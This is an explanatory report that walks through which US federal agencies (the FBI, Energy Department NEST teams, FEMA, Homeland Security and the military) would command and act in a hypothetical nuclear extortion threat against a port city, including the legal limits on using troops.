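The WMDSG combines investigative reports, intelligence, and technical analysis, and circulates the results in documents such as a "WMD Threat Profile". It also helps the FBI find and obtain specialists and equipment from other agencies. Much of its remaining work is "deconfliction", which means stopping one agency's operation from spoiling another's. For example, FEMA may be about to move relief trucks to a parking lot from which FBI agents are secretly watching a suspect. Someone in the WMDSG should notice the conflict and suggest a different lot.

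The group's influence comes mainly from what it knows. FEMA describes it as supporting, facilitating and contributing to decisions, and does not mention any power to give orders to the JOC or to other departments. If FEMA insisted on using that parking lot, the officials in the group would have to refer the dispute to their superiors.

The FBI can also open a separate command post for technical matters, the National Asset Command Post. Its Critical Incident Response Group, which trains and certifies the country's public safety bomb technicians, runs this post. The post supplies the technical information that responders collect from a device. If agents found the metal case in the photograph, the WMDSG would get images and measurements of it through this post. This keeps specialist discussion of the device separate from the much larger flow of tips, witness statements and equipment requests.

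In its law enforcement appendix, FEMA mentions that interagency advisers support both the on-scene commander and an official called the National Assets Commander, but it does not explain how the two divide decisions about a device. In the port city, they might disagree over whether to move in on the case at once or wait for more measurements. The public documents do not show which of them would prevail.

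### The advisers who fly in

The Domestic Emergency Support Team (DEST) gives the on-scene commander expert advice, which may be needed before all of these bodies are fully staffed. The FBI chooses the team's members according to the threat, from a roster that includes its own staff and staff from FEMA and the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services. For the port city, it might choose nuclear scientists, a military adviser, and a medical planner.

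The FBI picks and runs the team, but FEMA's Administrator is responsible for the policies and planning that govern its use and for helping get deployments approved. This arrangement may work well enough, since FEMA mostly acts before the team leaves and the FBI mostly acts afterward. It could cause trouble if the FBI wanted to use the team in a way that FEMA's policies did not cover.

Under the 2001 plan, the special agent in charge requested the team, and the FBI Director consulted the Attorney General before going to the National Security Council groups. FEMA now refers only to "agreed-upon policies and procedures" for approval, without naming who gives it. If the old procedure still applied, a request at 1 p.m. on Tuesday would have to pass through three levels of government while the deadline approached. The White House would have had reason to be involved, because the team takes scarce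 experts from several departments and another city might need them.

If the team arrives before the JOC is running, it can advise the special agent in charge directly. As planned in 2001, its consequence-management members would join the JOC once it opened and work under the senior FEMA official there. They would bring what they had learned, making the handover from a small command post to a large one less abrupt.

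### What goes up to the Attorney General and the President

By Tuesday evening, the White House is following events in the port city. The main forum is the National Security Council, whose committees bring together officials from the departments concerned. They can compare reports from the FBI, the Energy Department and the Defense Department, and prepare options for the President. Under the limits that Clinton's drafters set for one such group in 1995, a committee could ask why agents had not searched a pier, but could not order a search.

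Most decisions in the case never reach the President. The table lists the likely decision-makers for the main decisions. It uses the 2001 procedure where the 2023 annex does not update it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the threat is credible | The FBI, with experts from other agencies |
| Whether to watch, search or arrest a suspect | The FBI on-scene commander, with a judge's warrant where the law requires one |
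| Who goes with the DEST | The FBI |
| Whether to send the DEST | National Security Council groups in 2001; not stated in 2023 |
| Whether to use military units | The Secretary of Defense, after a request from the Attorney General |
| Whether to rule out terrorism | The Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director |
| Whether to evacuate the port | Usually state and local officials |
| Whether to declare a federal emergency | The President |
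| Whether to commute the prisoner's sentence | The President |

The Attorney General can also appoint a Senior Federal Law Enforcement Official to coordinate criminal investigation and law-enforcement intelligence in a complex incident. FEMA says this is rare, and the FBI remains the primary investigator of anything with a suspected link to terrorism. The appointment might help if the emergency led to several unrelated crimes, such as fraud and looting, while the FBI was looking for the sender. It would also add another senior official to a command structure that already has several.

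Officials must clear public statements with the White House, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. In this case they also have to prepare for a leak, because people in the governor's office, the state police and several federal agencies have seen the email.

If the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense disagree, the President is the only person who can give orders to both.

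### Answering the demand

The United States has long had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists. The Reagan administration's 1986 statement of the policy ruled out paying ransom, releasing prisoners and changing government policy in response to threats. The aim is to deter threats by showing that they don't win concessions. The 2001 plan also described deterrence through "a clear public position" as part of Clinton's policy.

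Negotiators could not promise to release the prisoner, because that would be a concession, but they could still talk to the sender. The 2001 signatories counted negotiation as a normal part of crisis management, and the JOC still has negotiators in its Operations Group. The negotiators could ask the sender to prove that he has a device, or tell him that a prison release takes longer than 48 hours. Each reply might give investigators more time or another clue to where he is.

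This policy is unusually hard to follow in a nuclear threat. In a kidnapping, the government accepts a risk to a few hostages to protect people who might otherwise be kidnapped later. In the port city, refusing to concede might lead to tens of thousands of deaths, and deterring the next blackmailer seems a remote benefit by comparison. A President might reasonably decide that the policy was not meant for such a case.

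But freeing the prisoner would not make the city safe, because the sender would still have the device, if there is one, and could make a second demand on Friday. Other people would also learn that they can get a prisoner freed by claiming to have a nuclear weapon, which is much easier than getting one. A concession makes the most sense if the sender can give something up first, such as the location of the device, but then he loses his leverage.

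Under the policy, officials below the President, including the on-scene commander, the FBI Director and the Attorney General, do not need to spend the 48 hours debating whether to give in. A negotiator can truthfully say that the decision is not hers. The President can depart from the policy because it is not a statute, and the Constitution lets him commute the man's sentence.

### When the search narrows to one place

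On Wednesday night, the task force matches the photograph to a storage yard beside the harbor. The on-scene commander has agents watch the gates. FBI bomb technicians are responsible for dealing with a suspected device, with help from Energy Department scientists and possibly military units.

If a city fire crew is already at the yard responding to a small fire, its chief controls the scene, and the FBI would not normally take over the crew. Under the 2001 plan, the senior FBI representative would join the chief in a unified command, in which agencies with authority at the scene share one command post. Federal agents would form their own branch of the operation, and an FBI representative would serve as deputy to the person in charge of all operations. The JOC, a few miles away, would set the wider strategy and stay in constant contact with the command post at the yard.

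This lets the FBI influence events from two places, but in one of them it is a partner of local officials. Firefighters can keep working under people they know. But decisions could be slow if the chief wanted his crew out of the yard immediately and the commander worried that fire engines leaving in a hurry would warn whoever was inside.

If agents find an empty case and arrest the person who sent the threat, the FBI still has to finish the criminal investigation, but the crisis teams can stand down once officials are confident that the sender had no accomplices. If a device goes off, the on-scene commander keeps law-enforcement authority while other agencies lead the rescue and relief work.

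### The part of the plan that is not public

FEMA's annex belongs to the federal plans for response and recovery. The separate Prevention Federal Interagency Operational Plan covers the investigative, intelligence and operational side of a terrorist threat. The government does not publish it because it contains sensitive information. According to FEMA, officials and other partners with a role in the response can request a copy through their local fusion center, an office that a state or large urban area runs to collect and share threat information.

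The missing plan matters a great deal in the port-city case because the annex, the most detailed current public plan, largely leaves out the 48 hours between the email and the deadline. FEMA acknowledges in a footnote that agencies might be asked to prepare or position people and equipment because of an imminent terrorist threat, but adds that the annex does not address this. The superseded 2001 plan covers those hours in more detail.

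An outsider can name the bodies the FBI would activate and most of their members, but would find it much harder to tell who would give the final order to deal with a device, whether the National Assets Commander could overrule the on-scene commander, or how long a White House committee could take to answer an urgent request. The unpublished plan or the classified presidential directive on terrorist incidents may settle some of these points.

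Secrecy is justified partly because a blackmailer who knew how long each approval took could set his deadline accordingly. But it also means that a mayor who has never asked for the plan may learn how the FBI works only after a threat arrives.

### When the Secret Service is already there

When a gathering such as a presidential inauguration is designated a National Special Security Event, the Secret Service leads the design and operation of its security. Under Clinton's 1998 directive on unconventional threats, the FBI remained responsible for dealing with a terrorist crisis and FEMA for dealing with the consequences.

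The July 4 fireworks on the National Mall in Washington first received this designation in 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. ABC News' *Authorities will have radiation-detecting aircraft, drone-takeover technology to guard July Fourth celebrations* (2026) reported that visitors had to pass through airport-style screening inside a perimeter with nearly 19 miles of fencing. NNSA crews checked for radiation from the air and walked the Mall with detectors in backpacks. The day before, officials said they were not tracking any credible threats.

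If the email had arrived on July 3 and named the Mall instead of the port, the FBI would still have evaluated the threat and looked for the sender, but the Secret Service would have run the gates. Much of the mobilization that takes up Tuesday in the port city would already have happened, since the agencies had planned together and their people were in place. But the Secret Service might have wanted to close the Mall immediately, while the FBI might have preferred to keep the gates open for another hour to watch for a suspect.

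Big events also draw staff away from other places. FBI Co-Deputy Director Christopher Raia told ABC News that the "vast majority" of the bureau's resources were helping in some way to protect the anniversary celebrations, the soccer World Cup and other gatherings. If someone had threatened a port city that weekend, its field office would have been competing with events across the country for help.

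### The FBI's capacity in 2026

The WMD Directorate was central to evaluating threats when FEMA published its annex in May 2023. FBI leaders have since moved many staff to immigration work. According to The New Republic's *Trump’s FBI Reassigned a Quarter of Entire Agency onto Immigration*, which drew on a count by The Intercept, 279 agents worked on immigration before January 2025 and more than 6,500 did by that September. Including other staff, 9,161 people worked on immigration during those nine months, nearly a quarter of the bureau.

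Counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, has lost people too. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter, who said that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their positions. They attributed this to FBI leaders' focus on violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson called the account false and said that its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people, including staff from partner agencies.

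Many offices in the Justice Department's National Security Division had also lost at least half of their employees, CNN reported, citing people familiar with the offices (Rabinowitz, 2026, *Kash Patel gutted FBI counterintelligence team tasked with tracking Iranian threats*). An Attorney General facing a nuclear threat would probably turn to this division for legal advice and prosecutors.

These figures are weak evidence about the WMD Directorate because they cover other parts of the FBI and the Justice Department. They are better evidence about the people who would work alongside it. A JOC needs investigators, analysts and surveillance teams, most of whom normally do other work. Agents on immigration duty could return to the field office in an emergency, but experience is harder to replace at short notice. NPR also reported that FBI Director Kash Patel has been moving analysts from headquarters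 to field offices, which some former officials think has merit. In the port city, that might give the on-scene commander more help nearby but leave fewer experienced analysts to support the WMDSG in Washington.

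## The Energy Department's nuclear teams under FBI direction

If the metal case in the storage yard held a real device, Energy Department scientists would understand it best, but they would advise the FBI, which would run the operation. The FBI leads because the response includes tracing the sender, obtaining warrants, making arrests and collecting evidence that a court will accept. There may also be nothing for a nuclear scientist to examine if the sender is bluffing.

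The physicist Cameron Reed traces the FBI's lead in NEST's domestic work to the Atomic Energy Act, under which the FBI investigates nuclear crimes. According to FEMA, the Coast Guard's Maritime Security Response Team has technical capabilities similar to those of the Energy Department's advisory teams, and its members also have federal law-enforcement authority. But even a team like that would need investigators in many places to find the sender and any accomplices, and the FBI already has such investigators.

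The drawback is that the on-scene commander may have to choose between options she can't assess herself. If two scientists disagree about how dangerous the case is, she has to decide which to believe.

### How the scientists came to support the FBI

The Energy Department's predecessor set up NEST, then short for Nuclear Emergency Search Team, in 1974 after a hoax showed the need for it. A speaker at a later U.S. House hearing recalled that an extortionist had demanded $200,000 in small bills, and that officials from the national laboratories had searched a city with detectors for a device that did not exist.

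Two Energy Department officials, Allen and Koopman (1978), wrote in *U.S. Department of Energy Response Capability to Nuclear Threats* that the department formed NEST to give the FBI technical assistance when someone threatened to set off a nuclear explosive or scatter radioactive material. The scientists' tasks included judging whether a threat was credible, which *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985) describes as one of the hardest problems because the answer determined whether the team should go at all. Once there, the team had to help the FBI find the device and the extortionists, and possibly negotiate with them.

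The scientists had a good deal of influence before anyone left for the scene, because the FBI had little reason to start a search if they thought a letter was nonsense. Once a search began, the scientists were one group of specialists among several.

Defense Department staff joined the FBI and the nuclear weapons laboratories in NEST's first major exercise, held in Idaho in 1977. Reed counts about 30 NEST exercises and deployments between 1975 and 1994. In one real case, in August 1980, extortionists left a bomb at a casino hotel near Lake Tahoe and demanded $3 million. The FBI, the military and NEST all sent bomb technicians, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023).

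Officials' descriptions and exercise records are a better public guide to the arrangement among the FBI, the Energy Department and the Defense Department than the agreements behind it. Two related agreements suggest how such documents work. In June 1982, the Energy, Defense and State Departments signed a memorandum dividing responsibility for "malevolent nuclear incidents" overseas. Many of the Energy Department's duties under it fell to NEST, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The FBI and NRC have a published agreement on nuclear threats inside the United States, based on the premise that their legal responsibilities are so closely related that they have to share information and respond together. In both cases, the agencies kept their own responsibilities and agreed on who would do what. Neither agreement is evidence of the exact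 terms of the three-way arrangement.

The military side of the work grew after 1992. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the Energy Department's emergency response office, told Congress in *Statement of Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty* that NEST's earlier procedures had been slow and very thorough because planners did not believe that terrorists would get a nuclear device and set it off without warning. NEST then began working with the Defense Department on ways to seize a terrorist's device and render it safe. She said that the two departments had practiced this extensively with the State Department for five years, and "more recently" with the FBI, which would lead the response inside the United States.

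In 2002, the department changed "Search" to "Support" in the team's name. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Detection and Counterterrorism, 1998-2009* explains that the new name highlighted NEST's support for the FBI at home and the State Department abroad. By then, NEST had become an umbrella term for several specialized teams.

### Four missions with different leaders

NEST supports the FBI in only part of its work. FEMA lists four missions in the 2023 annex, and the agency that NEST answers to in practice depends on which one it is carrying out:

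| NEST mission | What NEST contributes | Who usually leads the wider work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countering threats from weapons of mass destruction | Scientific advice on a search or a suspected device | FBI |
| Responding to accidents with American nuclear weapons | Specialists who know the weapon | The department with custody |
| Protecting the public from radioactive releases | Radiation measurements, maps of where material may spread, medical advice | FEMA after an attack; often another agency after an accident |
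| Nuclear forensics | Help in tracing where material came from | FBI, if there is a criminal investigation |

An attack could involve three of these missions at once. The same scientist might brief an FBI commander about a second device and later that day send radiation readings to a state health department.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an internal order that took effect in August 2026, differs slightly from FEMA's list. It describes three NEST missions as statutory: weapon accidents, public health and safety, and forensics. It does not include countering weapons of mass destruction among them, but calls for NEST to be able to recommend courses of action for that work "under national incident response policy". The order does not explain the difference, but it fits the scientists' advisory role when a terrorist may have a device.

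### What NEST can do on its own, for the FBI and for FEMA

Under the 2026 order, a single official, the NEST Director, approves the alert, activation and deployment of the teams. The Director also commands them during operations and is responsible for their safety and security from the time they leave home until they return. A crisis team, the Nuclear Incident Team, supports the Director from headquarters.

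If lives, critical infrastructure or important national interests are at stake and there is no time to follow the department's rules, the Director can depart from them but must justify the decision in writing within 24 hours. If department officials can't agree about a NEST response, the Deputy Secretary of Energy decides.

Under the Energy Department's order as written, NEST needs only its Director's approval. That is a shorter chain of approval than military units need, or than the DEST needed in 2001. The classified rules on terrorist incidents may add steps.

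NEST can also act before anyone calls an incident an attack. If a scrapyard finds an unidentified radioactive source, for example, a regional team from NEST's Radiological Assistance Program can help local officials work out how dangerous it is. According to Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response Assets* (2017), such a team normally arrived within four to six hours of being notified.

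In a terrorist threat, the FBI asks for help through its field office's WMD coordinator or the WMDSG at headquarters. NNSA staff may already belong to that group, in which case some of the department's scientists would be discussing the threat before their colleagues deployed. The FBI then sets the objectives, such as finding out what is in the case, but the NEST Director commands the people doing the work. Most scientists at the storage yard would therefore take orders from their own department.

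The DEST is the exception. A NEST scientist whom the FBI picks for that team comes under the FBI's operational control, but a colleague from the same laboratory who arrives with a NEST search team does not, even if the two are working side by side.

The FBI and the Energy Department may each have authority over the site. The FBI on-scene commander is responsible for the crime scene and its security. In an operation involving a nuclear device, bomb-usable material or classified parts, the senior Energy Department official who has custody of the material can declare a National Security Area on land the federal government does not own, to protect secrets and equipment. At the storage yard, the FBI would probably have custody first because the case is evidence, so this power would matter mainly if the Energy Department later took the material.

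After the President declares a disaster or emergency under the Stafford Act, FEMA can also call on NEST by issuing a "mission assignment", which directs another agency to use its resources for a particular need. FEMA may reimburse the agency, though generally not for work that is already the agency's legal responsibility.

State and local governments, the lead federal agency and the Federal On-Scene Coordinator can also request radiation monitoring. These requests activate the Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center (FRMAC), which brings together the radiation measurements that federal agencies make around an incident. The Energy Department leads the center at first, whichever agency leads the wider response. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* page describes the center's job as providing a single source of checked data. Without it, a governor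 might have to decide on an evacuation using conflicting maps.

### The power to place the scientists under Homeland Security

In 2002, Congress gave the new Secretary of Homeland Security a much stronger power over the same specialists. Section 504 of the Homeland Security Act, now 6 USC 321f, lets the Secretary direct the "Nuclear Incident Response Team" to operate as part of the Department of Homeland Security in an actual or threatened terrorist attack, a major disaster or any other emergency in the United States. While it does so, the team is "subject to the direction, authority, and control of the Secretary".

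The Nuclear Incident Response Team is mostly a legal label for people who already have jobs elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *6 USC 312* defines it to include the parts of the Energy Department that handle nuclear and radiological emergencies, including those that help with searches, the parts of the EPA that do similar work, and the Energy Department's center for treating radiation injuries. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the Nuclear Incident Team, which belongs to the Energy Department and stays there.

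When the Secretary is not using this power, the Energy Department and the EPA direct their own people, and they are always responsible for organizing, training and equipping them. The FEMA Administrator's role includes setting standards for the team, evaluating its performance and running exercises, even when FEMA has no authority to deploy it.

Direction, authority and control amount to command in the strict sense. The public plans give the FBI less authority than that over NEST as a whole, so on paper the Secretary of Homeland Security could give Energy Department scientists orders that the FBI on-scene commander could not.

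Section 321f does not mention the FBI or the Attorney General, so their roles have to be determined from other rules. The most natural reading is that the Secretary can take command of the specialists but not of the work they support, and that the Attorney General would remain responsible for the weapon and the investigation.

Under that reading, the Secretary could still make an FBI search much harder without taking it over. For example, if NEST were helping the FBI look for a device in the port city, the Secretary could use the 2002 power to send half the team to a contaminated town in another state.

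The agencies seem to expect to manage most incidents by agreement and hold the 2002 transfer power in reserve. The annex relies on mission assignments and on NNSA staff working inside the FBI's crisis team, neither of which requires a transfer. The 2026 order lists the Homeland Security Act among its references, but it describes the NEST Director as commanding operations and doesn't explain how that command would pass to another department.

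### Prominent Hunt

The FBI, Energy Department and Defense Department practice together every year in an exercise called Prominent Hunt. The latest took place around Colorado Springs from June 8 to 12, 2026. The participants pretended that a nuclear detonation had occurred on American soil and that nobody knew who was responsible. They collected simulated fallout so that laboratories could help trace the material to its source.

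*Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*, an account from the military's media service, DVIDS, describes a nuclear forensics exercise led by the FBI. Soldiers from an Army command that handles nuclear and chemical hazards took part, as did airmen from the Air Force unit that monitors compliance with nuclear treaties. NNSA specialists helped the collectors find the right debris and then checked that the samples were good enough for the laboratories. State and local police and emergency services also belong to the task force that does this work.

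The FBI's lead makes sense here, even though other agencies do nearly all the science, because the samples are evidence. If the FBI can't show where they came from and who handled them, a defense lawyer will attack the laboratory results. The FBI describes itself as the only federal agency with the jurisdiction and ability to investigate a nuclear incident, according to KOAA's *FBI hosts nuclear forensics training mission in Colorado Springs* (2026). That claim is fair for criminal investigation, but not for the rest of the response.

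The exercise has run every year since 2012, so the agencies are probably well practiced at this one task. Amanda Koldjeski, head of the FBI's Denver office, told the station that such training helps them identify gaps. Neither account mentions any gaps from June or describes participants having to choose between collecting debris, measuring radiation for the public and looking for another device. Such a choice would be a much harder test of FBI leadership.

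### A small pool with about a week of stamina

In the annex, FEMA calls the Energy Department's nuclear resources, including NEST, "a finite pool". The size of that pool is hard to tell because the department's 2026 order gives no headcount or budget. An old description on the SourceWatch wiki page *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* lists deployments ranging from a five-person advisory team to as many as 800 searchers and scientists.

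The Radiological Assistance Program has nine regions, each with at least three teams, and a standard team has eight people. If every region has the minimum three teams and all are fully staffed, the program has 27 teams and 216 people nationwide.

Many NEST members have other jobs at the Energy Department's laboratories, plants and sites. Managers there are supposed to encourage their employees to join and to credit the work in performance reviews. NEST's strength therefore depends partly on whether the laboratories keep enough staff and can spare them. The 2026 order calls for exempting NEST members from government shutdowns "to the extent possible". The order does not show whether the federal staff cuts since 2025 have affected the team, and FEMA's annex predates those cuts.

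According to FEMA, the Energy Department expects serious difficulty sustaining NEST's operations after "days to one week" of intense work unless other agencies provide substantial help of a similar kind. The teams spend some of that time getting started. In 2017, Wisconsin officials expected the first part of the monitoring team to take off within four hours of activation and the last part to be on its way within 24. The full interagency monitoring center could take up to 36 hours to become operational.

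When the emergency gives way mostly to cleanup and recovery, the EPA takes over leadership of the monitoring center from the Energy Department. The two agencies work out the conditions for this transfer for each incident, because nobody can specify them well in advance. After an attack, FEMA would still lead the wider response when the monitoring center is transferred.

The Energy Department can most easily hand monitoring over to the EPA when the handover is least urgent. If a small dispersal device contaminates a few blocks, the EPA can probably take over within days, and NEST can rest and prepare for the next call. After a nuclear detonation, people might still be sheltering or leaving a week later, and the Energy Department might have to keep leading the monitoring just as its own people were wearing out. Even after the handover, the EPA might need a lot of help from NEST, in which case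 FEMA expects the strain to continue. The EPA's mobile laboratories and sample-preparation trailers carry only about a week of supplies.

### When the second device competes with the first

Suppose a dispersal device goes off in a business district on Monday. The governor wants to know which neighborhoods people can safely stay in, and hospitals want advice about patients who may have inhaled radioactive dust. On Tuesday evening, the FBI gets a credible tip about a second device in another city. The bureau wants scientists to assess the tip and specialists to support a search, and it still needs help with evidence from the first attack.

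NEST's National Search Program supports searches, while a different team measures contamination. A doctor who advises on radiation injuries would be of little use in a search. But the groups share managers, communications, aircraft and laboratories, and some people may have skills useful for both jobs. The EPA can eventually take over monitoring in the business district, but under the annex it has no comparable role in searching for a terrorist's device.

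FEMA expects NEST to give priority to the work that does most to protect public health and safety. That could mean searching for a reported second device instead of spending another day on measurements for people already exposed, because finding the device before it goes off might protect more people. If the tip is false, the search will have needlessly delayed the measurements the governor is waiting for.

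Holding some teams back has a similar drawback. FEMA considers hidden exposure devices especially likely to come in groups, and warns that the federal response may change to keep resources available for later incidents. A team held in reserve for a third device can't measure contamination from the first, even if the governor wants it to.

Several groups would help decide where the teams go. At the disaster field office, a radiological branch allocates teams under guidance from a group of senior federal, state and local officials. The FBI can argue its case through the WMDSG, which is linked to that group. The Energy Department is supposed to work with FEMA and the other agencies to find more people and divide up the ones it has. If they can't agree, the NEST Director still approves where the teams go, and neither the FBI nor FEMA can ordinarily give the Director orders.

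The 2002 power could matter most here, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could use it to take command of the specialists and keep them in the business district. If the FBI thought that was a mistake, the Attorney General would have to persuade the Secretary or go to the President. Meanwhile, the search in the other city would continue with whoever was already there.

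## When and how the military can act

If armed people are guarding the device, or the FBI has run out of specialists, the Attorney General can ask the Defense Department for help. Bringing in soldiers is legally harder than bringing in Energy Department scientists, because American law generally keeps the armed forces out of police work such as searching houses and arresting suspects.

### The Posse Comitatus Act

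A posse comitatus was a group of residents whom a sheriff could summon to help him enforce the law. Since 1878, the Posse Comitatus Act has made it a crime to use federal troops in this way. The current law covers anyone who willfully uses the armed forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The maximum prison term is two years. The Act named only the Army and the Air Force until December 2021, when Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force.

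Troops can still help the police. *Terrorism and the Military's Role in Domestic Crisis Management* (Brake, 2001), a report for Congress, lists logistics, technical advice, facilities and training as permissible help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, courts have found violations of the Act when civilian officers made "direct active use" of military investigators, when military involvement pervaded the officers' work, or when soldiers exercised compulsory power over citizens. Activities with a military purpose do not violate the Act.

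At the storage yard in the port city, an Army bomb technician could tell FBI agents what he saw in an X-ray of the metal case, but he could not search the office next door for the sender's papers unless an exception applied.

According to material from the Oregon Legislature, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the Coast Guard or to National Guard members under state command. The material also cites a separate law, 10 USC 275, which requires the Secretary of Defense to bar troops from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law authorizes it.

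The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), a shorter version of the same study, attributes most of the Act's effect to the armed forces' own compliance. The military has long avoided civilian work that it thinks the Act forbids, so in an emergency, a commander's lawyers would probably want to know exactly which exception applied before troops entered a building.

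### Four routes to military help

Four laws matter most in a nuclear incident. Three of them can allow troops to do some police work. The fourth, the Stafford Act, covers relief work and gives troops no police powers.

| Route | Trigger | Who must agree | What troops may do | What they may not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 USC 831(f), on nuclear materials | An emergency that poses "a serious threat to the interests of the United States". Civilian police "are not capable of enforcing the law", and enforcement would be "seriously impaired" without military help | The Attorney General makes the request. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense jointly determine that there is an emergency. The Secretary determines that helping will not harm military preparedness | "Arrest persons and conduct searches and seizures" for violations of section 831, and protect people and property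 from those violations | Enforce unrelated laws |
| 10 USC 282, on weapons of mass destruction | A serious threat from such a weapon. Civilian expertise is "not readily available", military skills are "necessary and critical", and enforcement would be "seriously impaired" without them | The same two officials, who make the same determinations | Operate equipment to "monitor, contain, disable, or dispose of the weapon" | Generally, make arrests, or take a direct part in searching for evidence or collecting intelligence for law enforcement. There is a limited exception to protect life |
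| Insurrection Act, 10 USC 251–255 | A state asks for help against an insurrection, or the President considers that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it "impracticable to enforce the laws" through the courts. Another section covers some domestic violence and conspiracies | The President. He needs a state's request only under section 251 | Enforce the law or suppress the uprising, which can include police work | The Act has no list of forbidden actions, but constitutional limits still apply |
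| Stafford Act | The President declares an emergency or major disaster | FEMA assigns the task and the Secretary of Defense approves the use of troops | Relief work, such as transport, medical care and clearing debris | Police work, unless another law allows it |

Section 831(f) of the U.S. Code gives troops the clearest police powers. It applies despite the Posse Comitatus Act and doesn't require the President's approval. The Attorney General can delegate the request for military help only to a Deputy, Associate or Assistant Attorney General, so the FBI commander in the port city could not make it herself. The Secretary of Defense may refuse, or may make reimbursement a condition of helping. Soldiers conducting a search would still have to follow constitutional warrant rules.

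Congress moved this provision to subsection (f) in 2015, so older accounts call it 831(e). The current subsection (e) is a separate provision that lets the Attorney General ask for help within the Defense Department's ordinary rules on assisting police.

Section 282 covered only chemical and biological weapons until the end of 2011, when Congress removed that limit. Officials facing a nuclear device may now be able to use either section 282 or section 831(f). Using section 831(f) depends on whether civilian police can enforce the law, and using section 282 depends on whether civilian experts can deal with the weapon.

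Suppose the FBI has enough agents to arrest the people in the storage yard but nobody available who can handle the device. Section 282 would fit this case well. The case might not meet the test in section 831(f), because the agents could still make the arrests. Section 831(f) would be the better fit if the people in the yard outgunned every civilian force within reach.

The military's powers could also depend on the type of material. Section 831 does not appear to cover natural radium, for example. A dispersal device containing only radium could still be a weapon of mass destruction under section 2332a, so troops could help under section 282, but without the broad arrest powers of section 831(f).

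Section 282 also has an ambiguous exception. Joint regulations by the two departments may allow an arrest or search on "the following conditions". The first is that the action is necessary for the immediate protection of life and civilian officers can't take it. The second is that section 282's equipment provision or another law already authorizes it. The text doesn't join the conditions with "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether both must hold. If they must, the need to save a life does not by itself permit an arrest. If either is enough, the exception is much broader. The section preserves military authority that existed before September 1996, so its limits should not weaken the older powers in section 831(f).

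A related provision, 10 USC 283, lets troops help respond to bombings of public places, government buildings, transport systems and infrastructure. It also requires military bomb disposal units to follow section 282 in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. Section 282 was section 382 until 2016, and the U.S. Code's *Requests for military assistance to enforce prohibition in certain emergencies* still cites it by the old number.

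### When the President uses the Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act is broader but less suited to a hidden bomb. Its main section, in the U.S. Code (2023), refers to obstructions, "combinations" and rebellion. A group defending a nuclear device might qualify as a combination that prevents the courts from working normally. It is harder to call one man sending emails from an unknown address a combination, although the word "considers" in the section leaves that judgment to the President.

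In 2006, Congress amended another section of the Act to let the President use the armed forces during a natural disaster or terrorist attack, but it replaced that wording in 2008, according to the U.S. Code. Terrorism is no longer listed as a ground for using the armed forces, though a President can still argue that a terrorist attack meets one of the remaining tests.

The Act's procedure is also awkward. In Brake's account, the President first issues a proclamation ordering the people involved to stop and leave peacefully, then immediately signs an executive order letting the Secretary of Defense use active-duty troops. The order also requires the Secretary to coordinate law-enforcement policy with the Attorney General and lets the Secretary decide when to withdraw the troops. If the FBI is planning a surprise raid on the storage yard, a public proclamation could warn the people inside.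 The President could wait until the last minute to issue it, but then the troops would not have legal authority to act until just when they needed to move.

Presidents may also have some authority directly from the Constitution. Brake notes a generally accepted view that the President, as commander in chief, can use force to repel a sudden attack, although the Constitution does not expressly say so. This argument would be strongest after a detonation or when another was clearly about to happen, and much weaker while investigators were still deciding whether an emailed threat was a hoax.

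### Troops in disaster relief

More troops may respond to a nuclear attack under the Stafford Act than under any other legal authority, because the largest jobs afterward would be relief work. Under the Act, a governor can also request up to 10 days of emergency military work to save lives and property before the President decides whether to issue a declaration.

A soldier on a relief mission can drive an ambulance, set up a field hospital or carry water to people in shelters, but the mission gives him no power to arrest someone he sees breaking into a pharmacy. The governor could use police or state-controlled National Guard members to make arrests, or the President could invoke the Insurrection Act if disorder became serious enough.

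### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The latest available copies of the main statutes show no recent changes. The April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force*, the official heading for the Posse Comitatus Act, shows no amendment after 2021. The February 2026 copy of *Use of militia and armed forces to enforce Federal authority*, the main section of the Insurrection Act, shows none after its renumbering in 2016.

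The recent changes have come through deployments and lawsuits. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled in *Newsom v. Trump* that the administration's use of troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, and the government appealed. In December, the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Illinois* refused to let a National Guard deployment around Chicago go ahead while the lawsuit continued. For both deployments, the President had called up the Guard under 10 USC 12406, which is separate from the four routes in the table.

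Neither case involved a nuclear threat, so neither decided what soldiers could do under section 831(f). The cases may still affect how officials behave, because a Secretary of Defense who has seen a court examine what troops did at particular street corners has more reason to insist on a written request that meets the statute's requirements.

### Who gives the orders

When soldiers help the FBI, the bureau sets the task and their own commander decides how to do it. Most NEST scientists work under much the same arrangement. Brake gives the fullest public description of the military arrangement as it stood in 2001.

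Before sending anyone, the Defense Department considered whether a request was legal and appropriate, how dangerous it was, who would pay, and whether it would make the armed forces less ready for their main work. It also considered whether troops might use or face lethal force. Once a unit was at the scene, the FBI on-scene commander could ask the senior military officer there directly for support, which the officer planned and carried out. If the two disagreed about a request, it went to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense.

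Suppose the FBI commander asks an Army team to check the storage-yard office for booby traps before her agents search it. She can choose the office, but she can't order the team to go in through a particular door. If the team's officer thinks the approach is too dangerous, she can argue with him or take the disagreement to Washington.

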